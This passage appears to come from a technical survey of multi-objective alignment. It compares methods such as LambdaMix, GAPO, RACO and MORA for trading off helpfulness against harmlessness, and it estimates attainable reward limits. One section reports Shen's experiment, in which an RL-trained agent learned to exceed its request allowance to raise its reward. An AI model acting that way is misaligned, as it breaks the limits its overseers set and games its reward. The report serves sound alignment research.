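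1. Choose a pair of weights, such as 0.5 and 0.5.
2. Mix the adapters in those proportions and generate eight answers to each prompt.
3. Score every answer on both goals, and standardise each reward within its group of eight.
4. Combine the two standardised scores using the same weights.
5. Run a GRPO update with a KL penalty, changing every adapter that took part in the mixture.

Both adapters learn from both rewards unless the request gives one reward a weight of zero. Training starts with equal weights and gradually adds requests with more uneven weights. At inference, the user picks the weights, and the model needs no further training or scoring.

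Karouzos and Aletras trained the model on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and scored it with learned models of helpfulness and harm. They compared it with several conditioned models, averaged specialists, and two sets of five specialists trained at different reward weights. One set used GRPO and the other used GDPO, a variant that, like LambdaMix, standardises each reward separately. They also compared it with HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts), which trains a router to choose among two specialists and their average.

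These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. Hypervolume is calculated from rescaled scores. The last column shows the number of reversals out of all steps between neighbouring settings, counting both goals together.

| Method | Runs | Hypervolume | Span: helpful, harmless | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 0.874 | 1.93, 1.98 | 1 of 20 |
| Request in the prompt | 1 | 0.776 | 0.30, 0.38 | 5 of 20 |
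| HoE | 3 | 0.760 | 0.82, 0.74 | 8 of 20 |
| Averaged specialists | 2 | 0.743 | 0.51, 0.73 | 4 of 20 |
| GDPO specialists | 5 | 0.741 | 0.45, 0.63 | 2 of 8 |
| Panacea | 1 | 0.691 | 0.16, 0.12 | 10 of 20 |

Panacea's ten reversals are what noise alone would produce, so the requested balance had almost no reliable effect. The prompt-conditioned model also responded weakly. The researchers adapted both methods to GRPO themselves, and their comparison doesn't include MAESTRO, whose results suggest that requests in the prompt can work much better than they did here.

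At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the GDPO specialist trained for the same balance scored 5.040 and 7.747. LambdaMix's equal-weights setting beat all ten specialists on both scores, including those trained on only one of the goals. That setting alone has a hypervolume of 0.787, more than any rival's entire front.

LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on all three Qwen models, but HoE was ahead on Olmo 3 7B. The same thing happened on a second task, in which models solved school mathematics problems while obeying instructions such as a word limit.

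| Base model | Helpful–harmless: LambdaMix, HoE | Maths–instructions: LambdaMix, HoE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.791, 0.758 | 0.656, 0.581 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874, 0.760 | 0.810, 0.686 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855, 0.766 | 0.890, 0.823 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.763, 0.784 | 0.529, 0.558 |

The specialists' results on Olmo are harder to interpret. A path of averages begins and ends at two of the specialists, and helpfulness changed steadily along it, by 2.95 points in total. Yet the full set of GDPO specialists covered only 0.53 points. These figures can't both come from the same adapters, so LambdaMix's large lead over the Olmo specialists (0.763 against 0.471 for the better set) is weak evidence.

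A third task asked models to rewrite comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer. On Qwen3.5-9B, the standard version of LambdaMix scored 0.386, below averaged specialists at 0.419 and GRPO specialists at 0.426. Leaving out the separate standardisation of each reward raised its score to 0.438, the highest result. That narrow lead is weak evidence that LambdaMix is better, because there were only 111 test comments and two versions of LambdaMix to choose from after the test.

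Good control over average scores doesn't guarantee good control on each prompt. Karouzos and Aletras show three answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies instead. With equal weights, it explained how claims of scarcity work and scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained price anchoring and scored 8.0 and 7.8, higher than the equal-weight answer on both goals.

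### Why the specialists' curve was not the limit

One LambdaMix setting dominates all ten specialists, even though each specialist trained on 32,000 generated answers at a single reward weight and LambdaMix spread the same number across every weight. All of the models started from the same frozen Qwen3.5-9B, so the specialists' front was not the limit of what that base model could score.

Learning many balances explains at most part of LambdaMix's lead over the GDPO specialists. Karouzos and Aletras trained a control with LambdaMix's two adapters but with the mixture and the reward weights both fixed at 0.5. It barely responded to requests, but its hypervolume was 0.820, well above the specialists' 0.741. About three fifths of LambdaMix's lead therefore appeared without any training on different balances. The control had two adapters where each specialist had one, and this or some other difference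 in the training set-up was enough to move the front.

Varying only the mixture gave 0.814 and varying only the reward weights gave 0.796, both slightly worse than varying neither. Varying both gave 0.874 and a wide range of control. Varying both seems to matter more on the maths task, where the full method reached 0.810 but the two partial versions reached only 0.662 and 0.632, below the GRPO specialists' 0.695.

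The maths result is also useful because a program can check both scores, so a model can't raise them by exploiting a learned reward model. That might have happened on the helpfulness task, where Karouzos and Aletras didn't repeat the evaluation with a second scorer. They also don't report the variation between training runs or the final KL of each model. LambdaMix may have gained some of its lead by moving further from the reference model. If so, the specialists could be closer to the limit for their own KL than the plot suggests.

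LambdaMix gave users a better set of options, but they still had to give up some helpfulness for more harmlessness, since ten of its eleven settings on Qwen3.5-9B were undominated. On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, increasing the weight on accuracy raised accuracy from 47% to 95% but lowered the share of instructions followed from 98% to 75%.

### Choosing a tracing method

The table compares the three ways of tracing a front for two goals. The storage figures are for the adapters in Karouzos and Aletras's Qwen3.5-9B experiment and exclude the frozen base model.

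| | Reward-weight sweep | Weight averaging | One conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | One per point, typically 5 to 11 | One per goal, so 2 | Usually 1, though some methods add further rounds |
| Storage | One adapter per point: 33.1 million parameters for 5 | One adapter per goal: 13.2 million | 6.6 million with the request in the prompt, 13.2 million for LambdaMix |
| Control | Only the trained points | Any mixture, but its λ may not match the reward weight | Any request, by target scores or priorities |
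| Typical failure | Large gaps between points, or runs that stop short of their optimum | Mixtures that fall inside the front when the goals strongly conflict | Requests that have little effect, target scores that no answer can meet, or balances that training neglected |

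## Measuring how far the curve falls short of what is attainable

LambdaMix beat ten specialists that started from the same Qwen model, but that result doesn't show how much further the scores could improve. To investigate, a developer can either estimate the best attainable scores from the base model's own responses or train again with a different optimiser and see whether the curve moves outward.

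### Estimating the limit before training

The best policy for a reward r multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and that factor averages 1 over the reference model's responses. This makes it easy to work out the change in any score r′, whether or not r′ is the reward that training optimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}\right)$$

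In words, training for r raises r′ to the extent that the responses it makes more likely also score high on r′. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, published this result in May 2026. The right-hand side depends only on the reference model and the scorers, so a developer can estimate the gain in r′ without training anything.

When r′ and r are the same reward, the gain also equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the best policy and the reference model, one in each direction. Earlier work gave only an upper bound that grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and even the best policy may not reach it.

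The estimate for one prompt takes four steps:

1. Sample n responses from the reference model and score each one, giving rewards r₁ to rₙ.
2. Choose β and give each response a share $v_i = e^{r_i/\beta} / \sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}$.
3. Estimate the gain as the share-weighted average reward minus the plain average, $\sum_i v_i r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$.
4. Estimate the KL as $\sum_i v_i \ln(n v_i)$, which is algebraically the same as the paper's formula.

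Averaging over prompts gives one point on the curve of reward against KL, and other values of β give the rest.

Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 1 and 2. With β = 1, their shares are 7%, 20%, 20% and 53%, so the average reward rises from 1 to 1.46 at a KL of 0.22. As β approaches zero, the best response's share approaches 100%, and the estimates approach a reward gain of 1 at a KL of ln 4, or 1.39. The curve stops there, even if one in every hundred of the model's responses would score 3.

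The KL estimate cannot exceed ln n, where n is the number of samples per prompt, so a small sample understates the limit and ends the curve too early. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw both effects with 10 and 100 samples per prompt. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincided over most of the range. Their main safety estimate used 10,000 samples and extended to a KL of 9.14, just under the maximum of 9.21.

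### How close existing methods come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with PPO, GRPO and best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N, the model generates N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. The safety experiment used Zephyr-7B and prompts from BeaverTails, while the summary experiment used Pythia-1B and Reddit posts. Each task had its own reward model. The table gives the largest gain in reward that each method reached within the KL range of the estimate.

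| | Estimated limit | Best-of-N | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summaries | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

GRPO reached 77% of the limit on safety and 73% on summaries. PPO reached 75% and 55%, and the 55% comes from a run that the researchers considered too noisy to include in their main plot. Both algorithms were also below the limit at every KL tested, so stopping too early doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

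The shortfall did not come from a careless search either. The researchers tried 13 settings of each algorithm for safety and 15 for summaries. PPO's largest gain on safety ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 depending on the settings, and the worst setting reached only a third of the limit.

In the table, best-of-N nearly matches the limit partly because, with 10,000 samples and a very small β, the estimate gives almost all the weight to the best sample, which best-of-10,000 also selects. Best-of-N also stayed on or near the curve at smaller values of N, and that agreement is more informative.

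Best-of-N is a useful check because a developer can run it, while the estimated limit describes an ideal policy. If best-of-N scores well above a trained model at the same KL, the base model can already produce better responses, but training has not made them common enough. A single network might still be unable to produce them reliably on the first attempt. Best-of-N avoids this problem by generating N responses to every request, so a large N takes a lot of compute in everyday use.

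### Predicting a curve for two rewards

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested one reward at a time, but their theorem allows the optimised reward and the measured reward to differ. A prediction for two rewards follows from it, although this is a derivation from the theorem and not an experiment in the paper. Take the weighted sum r_w = w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂ as the optimised reward, and measure helpfulness and safety separately. The gain in each is

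$$\Delta_k(w,\beta) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r_k,\; \frac{e^{\,r_w/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r_w/\beta}\right]}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

In practice, the developer would:

1. Sample about 1,000 responses to each prompt from the base model, and score every response for both helpfulness and safety.
2. Pick a reward weight w and calculate the shares from the combined reward r_w.
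3. Use those shares to average the helpfulness scores, and again to average the safety scores.
4. Adjust β until the estimated KL, averaged over prompts, meets the budget.
5. Repeat for other weights, and plot the predictions beside the trained models.

Every weight uses the same samples, so computing the whole curve takes only one round of generation and scoring. An ideal policy could reach any point on the curve, and no policy could go beyond it within the same KL. The distance between a traced front and this curve is therefore the room for improvement.

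Sample size matters especially when some responses are rare. In the three-response example, Base 1 gives its partial answer 5% of the time, so ten samples have about a 60% chance of missing it. If they do, the predicted front is a straight line between refusing and complying, so a good compromise looks impossible.

Best-of-N extends to two rewards in the same way. The developer keeps the response with the highest r_w and measures both qualities. The KL of best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16, so it is easy to choose an N that fits the KL budget. In the theorem, r′ can also be a scorer that was not used in training. The result would then predict whether optimising the training rewards is likely to help on an independent test.

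Each predicted curve applies to one base model, one set of reward models and one KL budget. Improving the base model or correcting a reward model changes the limit. The estimates are less reliable when β is small, because a few high-scoring samples get most of the weight.

Errors in the reward models carry over into the prediction, and they matter more as β falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a case relevant to helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. A reward model could then add any constant to the score of every refusal and fit the comparisons equally well. The predicted balance between answering and refusing would depend on that constant, which the data don't determine.

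Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the biases that they share.

### When one update helps one goal and hurts the other

A gap below the limit doesn't explain itself, but the way training combines the two goals is a natural suspect. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a small-step version of the covariance formula. After a small update towards the combined reward, the change in r₁ is proportional to

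$$w\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

where the variance and covariance are taken over the current policy's responses. If the rewards have equal variance and a correlation of −0.5, r₁ falls whenever its weight is below one third. The combined reward still rises, so nothing in the training objective signals a problem.

Gradient-correcting methods are designed to prevent this at each update. The gradient for a goal is the direction in parameter space that improves that goal fastest. Two gradients conflict when they point more than 90 degrees apart, because a step along either one then makes the other goal worse.

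A model with only two parameters might have a gradient of (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety. Adding the two with equal weights gives a step that improves helpfulness but worsens safety. The table compares this step with three corrected steps of the same length. The last column gives the weight on helpfulness that would make a plain weighted sum point in the same direction as the step in that row.

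| Method | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety | Matching weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | +3.88 | −0.28 | 0.50 |
| MGDA | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.20 |
| GAPO | +2.03 | +0.70 | 0.26 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | +3.03 | +0.29 | 0.33 |

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, takes the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. If that average is zero, no small step improves both goals. Otherwise, a small enough step improves them equally. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, object that the goal with the smaller gradient dominates the update, although a small gradient may mean the goal has little room to improve. MGDA also ignores the user's priorities.

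The GAPO method first divides each gradient by its length. In the standard version, each goal then improves in proportion to the length of its original gradient, so the goal with more to gain improves faster. A second version, P-GAPO, adds the rescaled gradients, weighted as the user chooses. This gives the user control but no longer guarantees that both goals improve. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the step in the example would lower safety again.

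*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced CAGrad, which starts from the user's weighted sum and applies a correction whose size is limited by a constant c. Within that limit, CAGrad looks for the step that most helps whichever goal would gain least. At c = 0 the step is the ordinary weighted sum, and a large c gives nearly the same step as MGDA.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* introduces RACO, which applies CAGrad to DPO with one preference loss per goal. When the user's weights are uneven, the correction can give too much weight to the less important goal, so RACO caps each goal's weight in the correction at the user's weight for that goal. If the user chose weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's weights were 0.3 and 0.7, the cap would change the correction's weights to 0.3 and 0.2, reducing the second goal's share from 70% to 40%.

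### The gains these methods report

Li and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The scores below are for equal treatment of the two goals, and higher is better on both.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
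| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

GAPO beat MGDA on both scores and came far closer to matching the better specialist on each score than choosing between the two specialists at random would. This comparison did not include a fixed weighted sum, but Li and colleagues compared one with P-GAPO in a separate test at four weights. P-GAPO mostly did better at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The scores in both tests come from the reward models used to train the policies, so some of the gains may not carry over to another scorer.

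RACO's results cover more models. On Reddit summaries, the two goals were quality and brevity, which conflicted in 60% of the training pairs because the better summary was also longer. When one goal was weighted more heavily, a plain weighted DPO loss and a rival method, AMoPO, generally improved that goal but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO's front was outermost on both Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

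The safety results were less consistent. RACO had better fronts on BeaverTails, but when GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two other methods, RACO's win rates ranged from about 43% to 79%, with several below 50%. The paper attributes the low win rates to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first, while RACO sometimes gave up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the win rates do little to confirm that RACO's fronts are better.

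### The case for a well-tuned weighted sum

Every corrected step in the two-parameter example matches the step of a weighted sum at some other weight, and this would hold with other numbers too. An older method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, and *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that this only rescales the two losses at each step. If the scaling hardly changes during training, a fixed weighted sum should do just as well.

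RACO's own convergence theorem also supports this. Any parameters RACO converges to are also a stationary point of the plain weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. The correction could still lead to a better stationary point or get there sooner, but in theory training on the weighted sum alone could have stopped at the same point.

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, had this argument before the methods reached language model alignment. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. They traced a front by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, then trained the same network with MGDA, PCGrad and several similar methods. Every method reached a point on the front that the weighted sums had already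 traced. In most runs, the methods' weights barely changed.

With French and Romanian, the weighted sum did better. One mixture gave the best test results in both languages, and none of the more elaborate methods found it. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* reports a similar result on other tasks, including reinforcement learning. A plain sum of the losses with standard regularisation matched or beat the specialised optimisers.

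The evidence from language models is more mixed. Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining goals, four of which work on gradients, in training models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak under MGDA, compared with 0.14 under a weighted sum. On Qwen3-1.7B, the weighted sum lost 0.20 and was the only method whose decline was large enough to count as interference. These are single runs, but they show that a ranking of optimisers on one base model may not hold on another.

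PAMA, an alternative to MGDA that needs less computation and works on rewards instead of gradients, has had even less consistent results. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reports that it beat weighted sums on models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, but in Lu and Jiang's runs it failed to learn on both small Qwen models. This may be because PAMA limits how much it reinforces a response based on the goal where the response does worst, and ignores any response that is below average on even one goal. When the goals conflict, few responses may be at least average on all of them.

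New methods continue to appear. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) still cites gradient interference as its reason for abandoning the plain sum.

### What a fair comparison needs

A new optimiser should be compared with a whole front of weighted-sum models, not a single one. A corrected method with a nominal weight of 0.5 may behave like a weighted sum at 0.3, so comparing the two at 0.5 could make movement along the front look like movement beyond it. For example, Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a goal's weight when training seems to be neglecting that goal. It increased final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but by then accuracy had 74% of the total weight and brevity had fallen from 0.959 to 0.859. The natural comparison would be a fixed weighted sum with 74% of the weight on accuracy.

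Ranking methods by one average score has a similar problem. When Xin and colleagues changed the languages' weights in the average, the best gradient method went from MGDA to PCGrad, although both were on the same front.

Both sides of a comparison also need equally thorough tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated a common shortcut, in which a researcher tries only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Results varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three rates as with the random seed, measured by standard deviation. Running a badly tuned baseline with five seeds would therefore produce a small error bar around the wrong score. RACO's constant c was tuned separately for different model families, ending at values from 0.4 to 0.8, so its baselines should get a search of similar size.

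Comparisons should also match compute. *FAMO* (2023) notes that methods such as MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad calculate and store a separate gradient for every goal. In the translation experiments, this slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues used the same training time to train a network four times as deep with a plain weighted sum, and the whole front moved outward. Li and colleagues reduced the computation by using gradients from the last layer only, so their correction ignores conflicts in the rest of the network.

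To compare two trained fronts, the models need the same starting point, reward models and KL budget. Plotting the estimated limit and a few best-of-N points alongside them helps show whether the optimisers are the problem. If the best-of-N points lie well outside both fronts at the same KL, both optimisers have missed better tradeoffs that the base model can reach. If the fronts lie close to the estimated limit, a better optimiser would gain little, and the developer has to change the base model, the rewards or the KL budget to improve further.

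## Changing the training data and the kinds of answer a model gives

A developer can test whether the training data cause a tradeoff by changing only the data, or the kinds of answer that training rewards, and tracing the curve again with the same base model, scorers, test prompts and KL limit. If the new models score higher on one goal with the same score on the other, the curve has moved outward. If they land elsewhere on the old curve, the change has only shifted the balance between the two goals.

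Testing a single new model often isn't enough to tell whether new data improved the tradeoff or only produced a different point on the old curve. Suppose a model trained on new data answers 85% of harmless requests and refuses 92% of harmful ones. A random mixture of the earlier cautious and permissive chatbots would refuse only about 85% of harmful requests at that level of helpfulness. But the old data might also have produced 92% at an intermediate reward weight, so the developer needs to compare the new model with the whole old curve.

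If the curve moves outward while everything else stays the same, the old curve was not the base model's limit. The scoring rules are the hardest thing to keep the same, because developers who start rewarding a new kind of answer usually change the rules to give it credit.

### Changing the proportions of the data

The simplest change is to vary the share of training data that concerns safety, which mostly moves the model along the Pareto front. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) did this in supervised fine-tuning. A larger share of safety examples made the models safer and helped the safety survive later fine-tuning, but usefulness gradually fell. At very high shares, immediate safety stopped improving while usefulness kept falling.

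Successive training stages can move a model back and forth along a tradeoff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that got better at refusing harmful requests during reinforcement learning but worse at answering harmless ones. The next stage had the opposite effect. Replacing the 100-billion-parameter teacher model used for safety with a 501-billion-parameter one, with the same data and recipe, cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The large gain and small loss suggest that the front moved outward, but two points aren't enough to confirm it.

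Changing the proportions of the training data can also seem to fix a problem when it only delays it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete computing jobs with a limited allowance of external requests. The reward counted completed work, so an agent could get a higher reward by exceeding its allowance. In some training tasks the allowance was tight enough for this to happen, and in others the agent had permission to use more requests.

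After the same amount of training, the agent exceeded its allowance in order to profit in 18.8% of restricted tests when tight-allowance tasks made up 25% of the training data, compared with 81.3% when they made up all of it. The agent trained on the 25% mixture also did slightly better on authorised tasks, scoring 0.999 compared with 0.983. With further training, though, it exceeded its allowance in 97.9% of restricted tests. A developer who looked only at the early comparison would have concluded that changing the data had moved the front outward, but the improvement was temporary.

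### Tool-using agents on one downward line

Benjamin Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* tested training data aimed at safety, at helpfulness and at both. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as an agent and another simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without specifying the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

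Judge models score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. These are typical scores:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Tries to complete it unsafely and fails | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| Points out what is missing and offers options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

Plaut ran 27 models on every task, which gave 3,888 trajectories, each the full record of one attempt. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each trajectory for safety and helpfulness. Plaut used pairs of trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points as training data for DPO, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 on safety, on helpfulness, on one and then the other (in both orders), or on the average of the two scores. Each run used half the tasks for training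 and half for testing, and the judge that had not labelled the training data scored the test results.

The changes from the starting models fell near a single downward-sloping line, with an R² of 0.77, or 0.75 with larger adapters. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain remained, measured against a model trained on helpfulness alone. When safety training came second, 4% to 11% of the helpfulness difference remained.

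Across the trajectories in the training data, by contrast, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated, with an R² of 0.01. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a trajectory is one attempt at one task, while each point on the line is a trained model's average over many tasks, two judges and three random seeds.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of outright refusals (3 for safety, 0 for helpfulness), unsafe completions (1, 3), safe completions (3, 3) and failed unsafe attempts (1, 0). The two scores have zero correlation in this pool. Now suppose training changes only how often a model refuses instead of completing the task unsafely. The resulting models' average scores will fall on a downward line with an R² of 1. The low correlation in the data is therefore compatible with a strong tradeoff between models, and the strong tradeoff doesn't mean the data lacked answers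 that were both safe and helpful.

The single line also combines two sets of runs with quite different results. The paper lists the scores for every model, and averaging them over the four models at β = 0.05 gives these changes from the starting models:

| Trained on | GPT-5 mini's labels, scored by Qwen: helpful, safe | Qwen's labels, scored by GPT-5 mini: helpful, safe |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.00, +0.25 | 0.00, +0.01 |
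| Safety | −0.99, +0.97 | −0.48, +1.12 |
| Both at once | −0.90, +0.92 | −0.19, +0.65 |

Safety training lowered helpfulness by about one point per point of safety gained in one set of runs, and by less than half a point in the other. Both sets used the same base models, so the slope of the tradeoff depends on the labels, the scorer or both. In the set with the smaller loss, Phi 4 improved on both scores when it was trained on helpfulness and then safety with β = 0.1. Its safety rose from 1.30 to 2.02 and its helpfulness from 2.20 to 2.30, though the helpfulness gain may be noise.

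Helpfulness training left average helpfulness unchanged. Plaut doubts that this training was ineffective in general but doesn't rule it out, and these averages make that possibility more plausible. The line therefore mostly reflects the losses from safety training.

### Why the agents missed the better strategies

Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, a shortage of data, a fundamental interaction between safety and helpfulness, or something else. The tasks themselves probably don't force a conflict between the two, because GPT-5.1 averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety with Qwen as the judge.

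The evidence for a shortage of data is stronger. The datasets for training on both goals had 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while the single-goal datasets had between 10,151 and 13,380. Training made three passes over the smaller datasets instead of one, but repeating the same pairs doesn't add new comparisons.

The rule for choosing pairs also left out the most useful comparisons. No trajectory can average more than 3, so with a required gap of 2, the rejected trajectory must average 1 or less. An outright refusal averages 1.5, and an unsafe completion averages 1.5 to 2. The combined data therefore never presented a safe completion as better than either. The data could only steer the models away from worse behaviour, such as failed unsafe attempts. Reducing the gap to 1 would add the missing comparisons, and repeating the experiment with only that change would directly test this explanation.

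DPO may also be part of the cause, since it learns from a fixed set of trajectories, most of which came from other models. Shen used reinforcement learning instead, so the agent learned from its own attempts. The training reward was the amount of work minus a penalty of 1 for any violation during the attempt. If the penalty exceeds the extra reward available from breaking the rules, an ideal optimiser would learn a compliant strategy.

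| | Base model | Reward for work only | With violation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely under a tight allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done when authorised to use more | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty produced an agent that was better than the base model on both measures, though it did slightly less authorised work than the agent trained on work alone. Shen's tasks are easier in one respect, because the prompt states the rules and a program can check every violation. A ToolEmu agent has to work out for itself that deleting files might destroy something important. The result shows that agent training can improve both kinds of score, but it can't show that reinforcement learning would move Plaut's line.

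### Combining two requests in one prompt

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness to the training prompts. They argue that a purely harmful request leaves a model little room to be both safe and helpful, so training on such requests teaches it to give up helpfulness. Their method, MORA (multi-objective reward assimilation), rewrites the prompts.

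Huang and colleagues first checked whether drawing more responses to each prompt would help. On safety prompts, over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and the distribution hardly changed between 16 and 64 samples. If the distribution covers all the responses, this is expected, because drawing more samples from an unchanged model only measures the same distribution more precisely. The training runs are a better test. For these, they paired high- and low-scoring responses and trained a Llama 3 model on the pairs with DPO.

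| Training | Responses per prompt | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| One goal after the other | 16 | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| One goal after the other | 32 | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| One goal after the other | 64 | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Both goals at once | 16 | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both goals at once | 32 | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Both goals at once | 64 | 99.4% | 54.3% |

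Sampling more responses did not consistently improve the results. The table also weakens the argument that the prompts caused the conflict, since at least part of it came from the training schedule. With 16 responses per prompt and no rewriting, training on both goals at once instead of in sequence raised the helpfulness win rate by about 15 points and left harmlessness almost unchanged.

MORA then builds new training data as follows:

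1. Find safety prompts on which the model's responses are unhelpful on average.
2. Ask a language model to combine each one with an unrelated harmless request, in four different versions.
3. Generate eight responses to each version, classify them as safe or unsafe, and score them with a reward model.
4. Discard versions whose responses are all safe or all unsafe, and keep the one with the largest gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one.
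5. Use those two responses as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO.

Rewriting the prompts also introduces a new kind of answer, a partial refusal. For example, one prompt combined a question about balancing the equation for burning methane with a passing request for instructions to make a bomb. The starting model answered the chemistry question and then moved on to the bomb, while the trained model explained the chemistry but declined to help with the bomb.

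Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these examples. The models compared below were trained on both goals at once, with a different helpfulness dataset from the one in the sampling test. RSDPO-W picks the pairs of responses with the largest reward gap, and MO-ODPO trains a conditioned model.

| Method | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
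| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA's model dominates the other three, but the methods differed in their training responses as well as their prompts. MORA used fresh responses from the model it was training, while the rival methods used existing public ones. In the sampling test, plain DPO on fresh responses was at least 97.5% harmless in every run, without combined prompts. Fresh responses could therefore explain most of MORA's lead over plain DPO on harmlessness. They are less able to explain its lead on helpfulness. Some of that lead may come from length, since the judge model that picked the winners may have favoured longer answers. In the published example about Thanksgiving turkeys, MORA's answer is more than three times as long as the starting model's.

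Another experiment added up to 5,000 combined examples to a fixed set of 10,000 ordinary safety examples. The helpfulness win rate rose to 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%. This is good evidence that the combined examples help, though it would be stronger with a control that added the same number of fresh responses to separate requests, all in one training run.

The scoring method is also evidence against single-intent prompts being the fundamental cause of the tradeoff. The harmlessness and helpfulness scores come from separate sets of prompts, so no test prompt forces the model to choose between the two. The more likely problem is that the model learns to refuse harmful requests and then refuses harmless ones too. Combined prompts may help because they show the model where to stop refusing.

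The order of training still mattered after the rewriting. MORA's win rate was 73.2% when helpfulness training came last and 64.4% when safety training came last. Harmlessness was above 99% in both cases.

### Explaining a refusal

Safety training can also reward a better kind of refusal. *Constitutional AI* set out to train an assistant that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections, instead of evading them. It replaced human labels for harmlessness with a short list of written principles, the constitution, and worked in two stages:

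1. A helpful model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. Another model learns from the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning.
2. A language model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. Its choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback. In a summary, Anthropic (2023) called this a "Pareto improvement" over the standard method.

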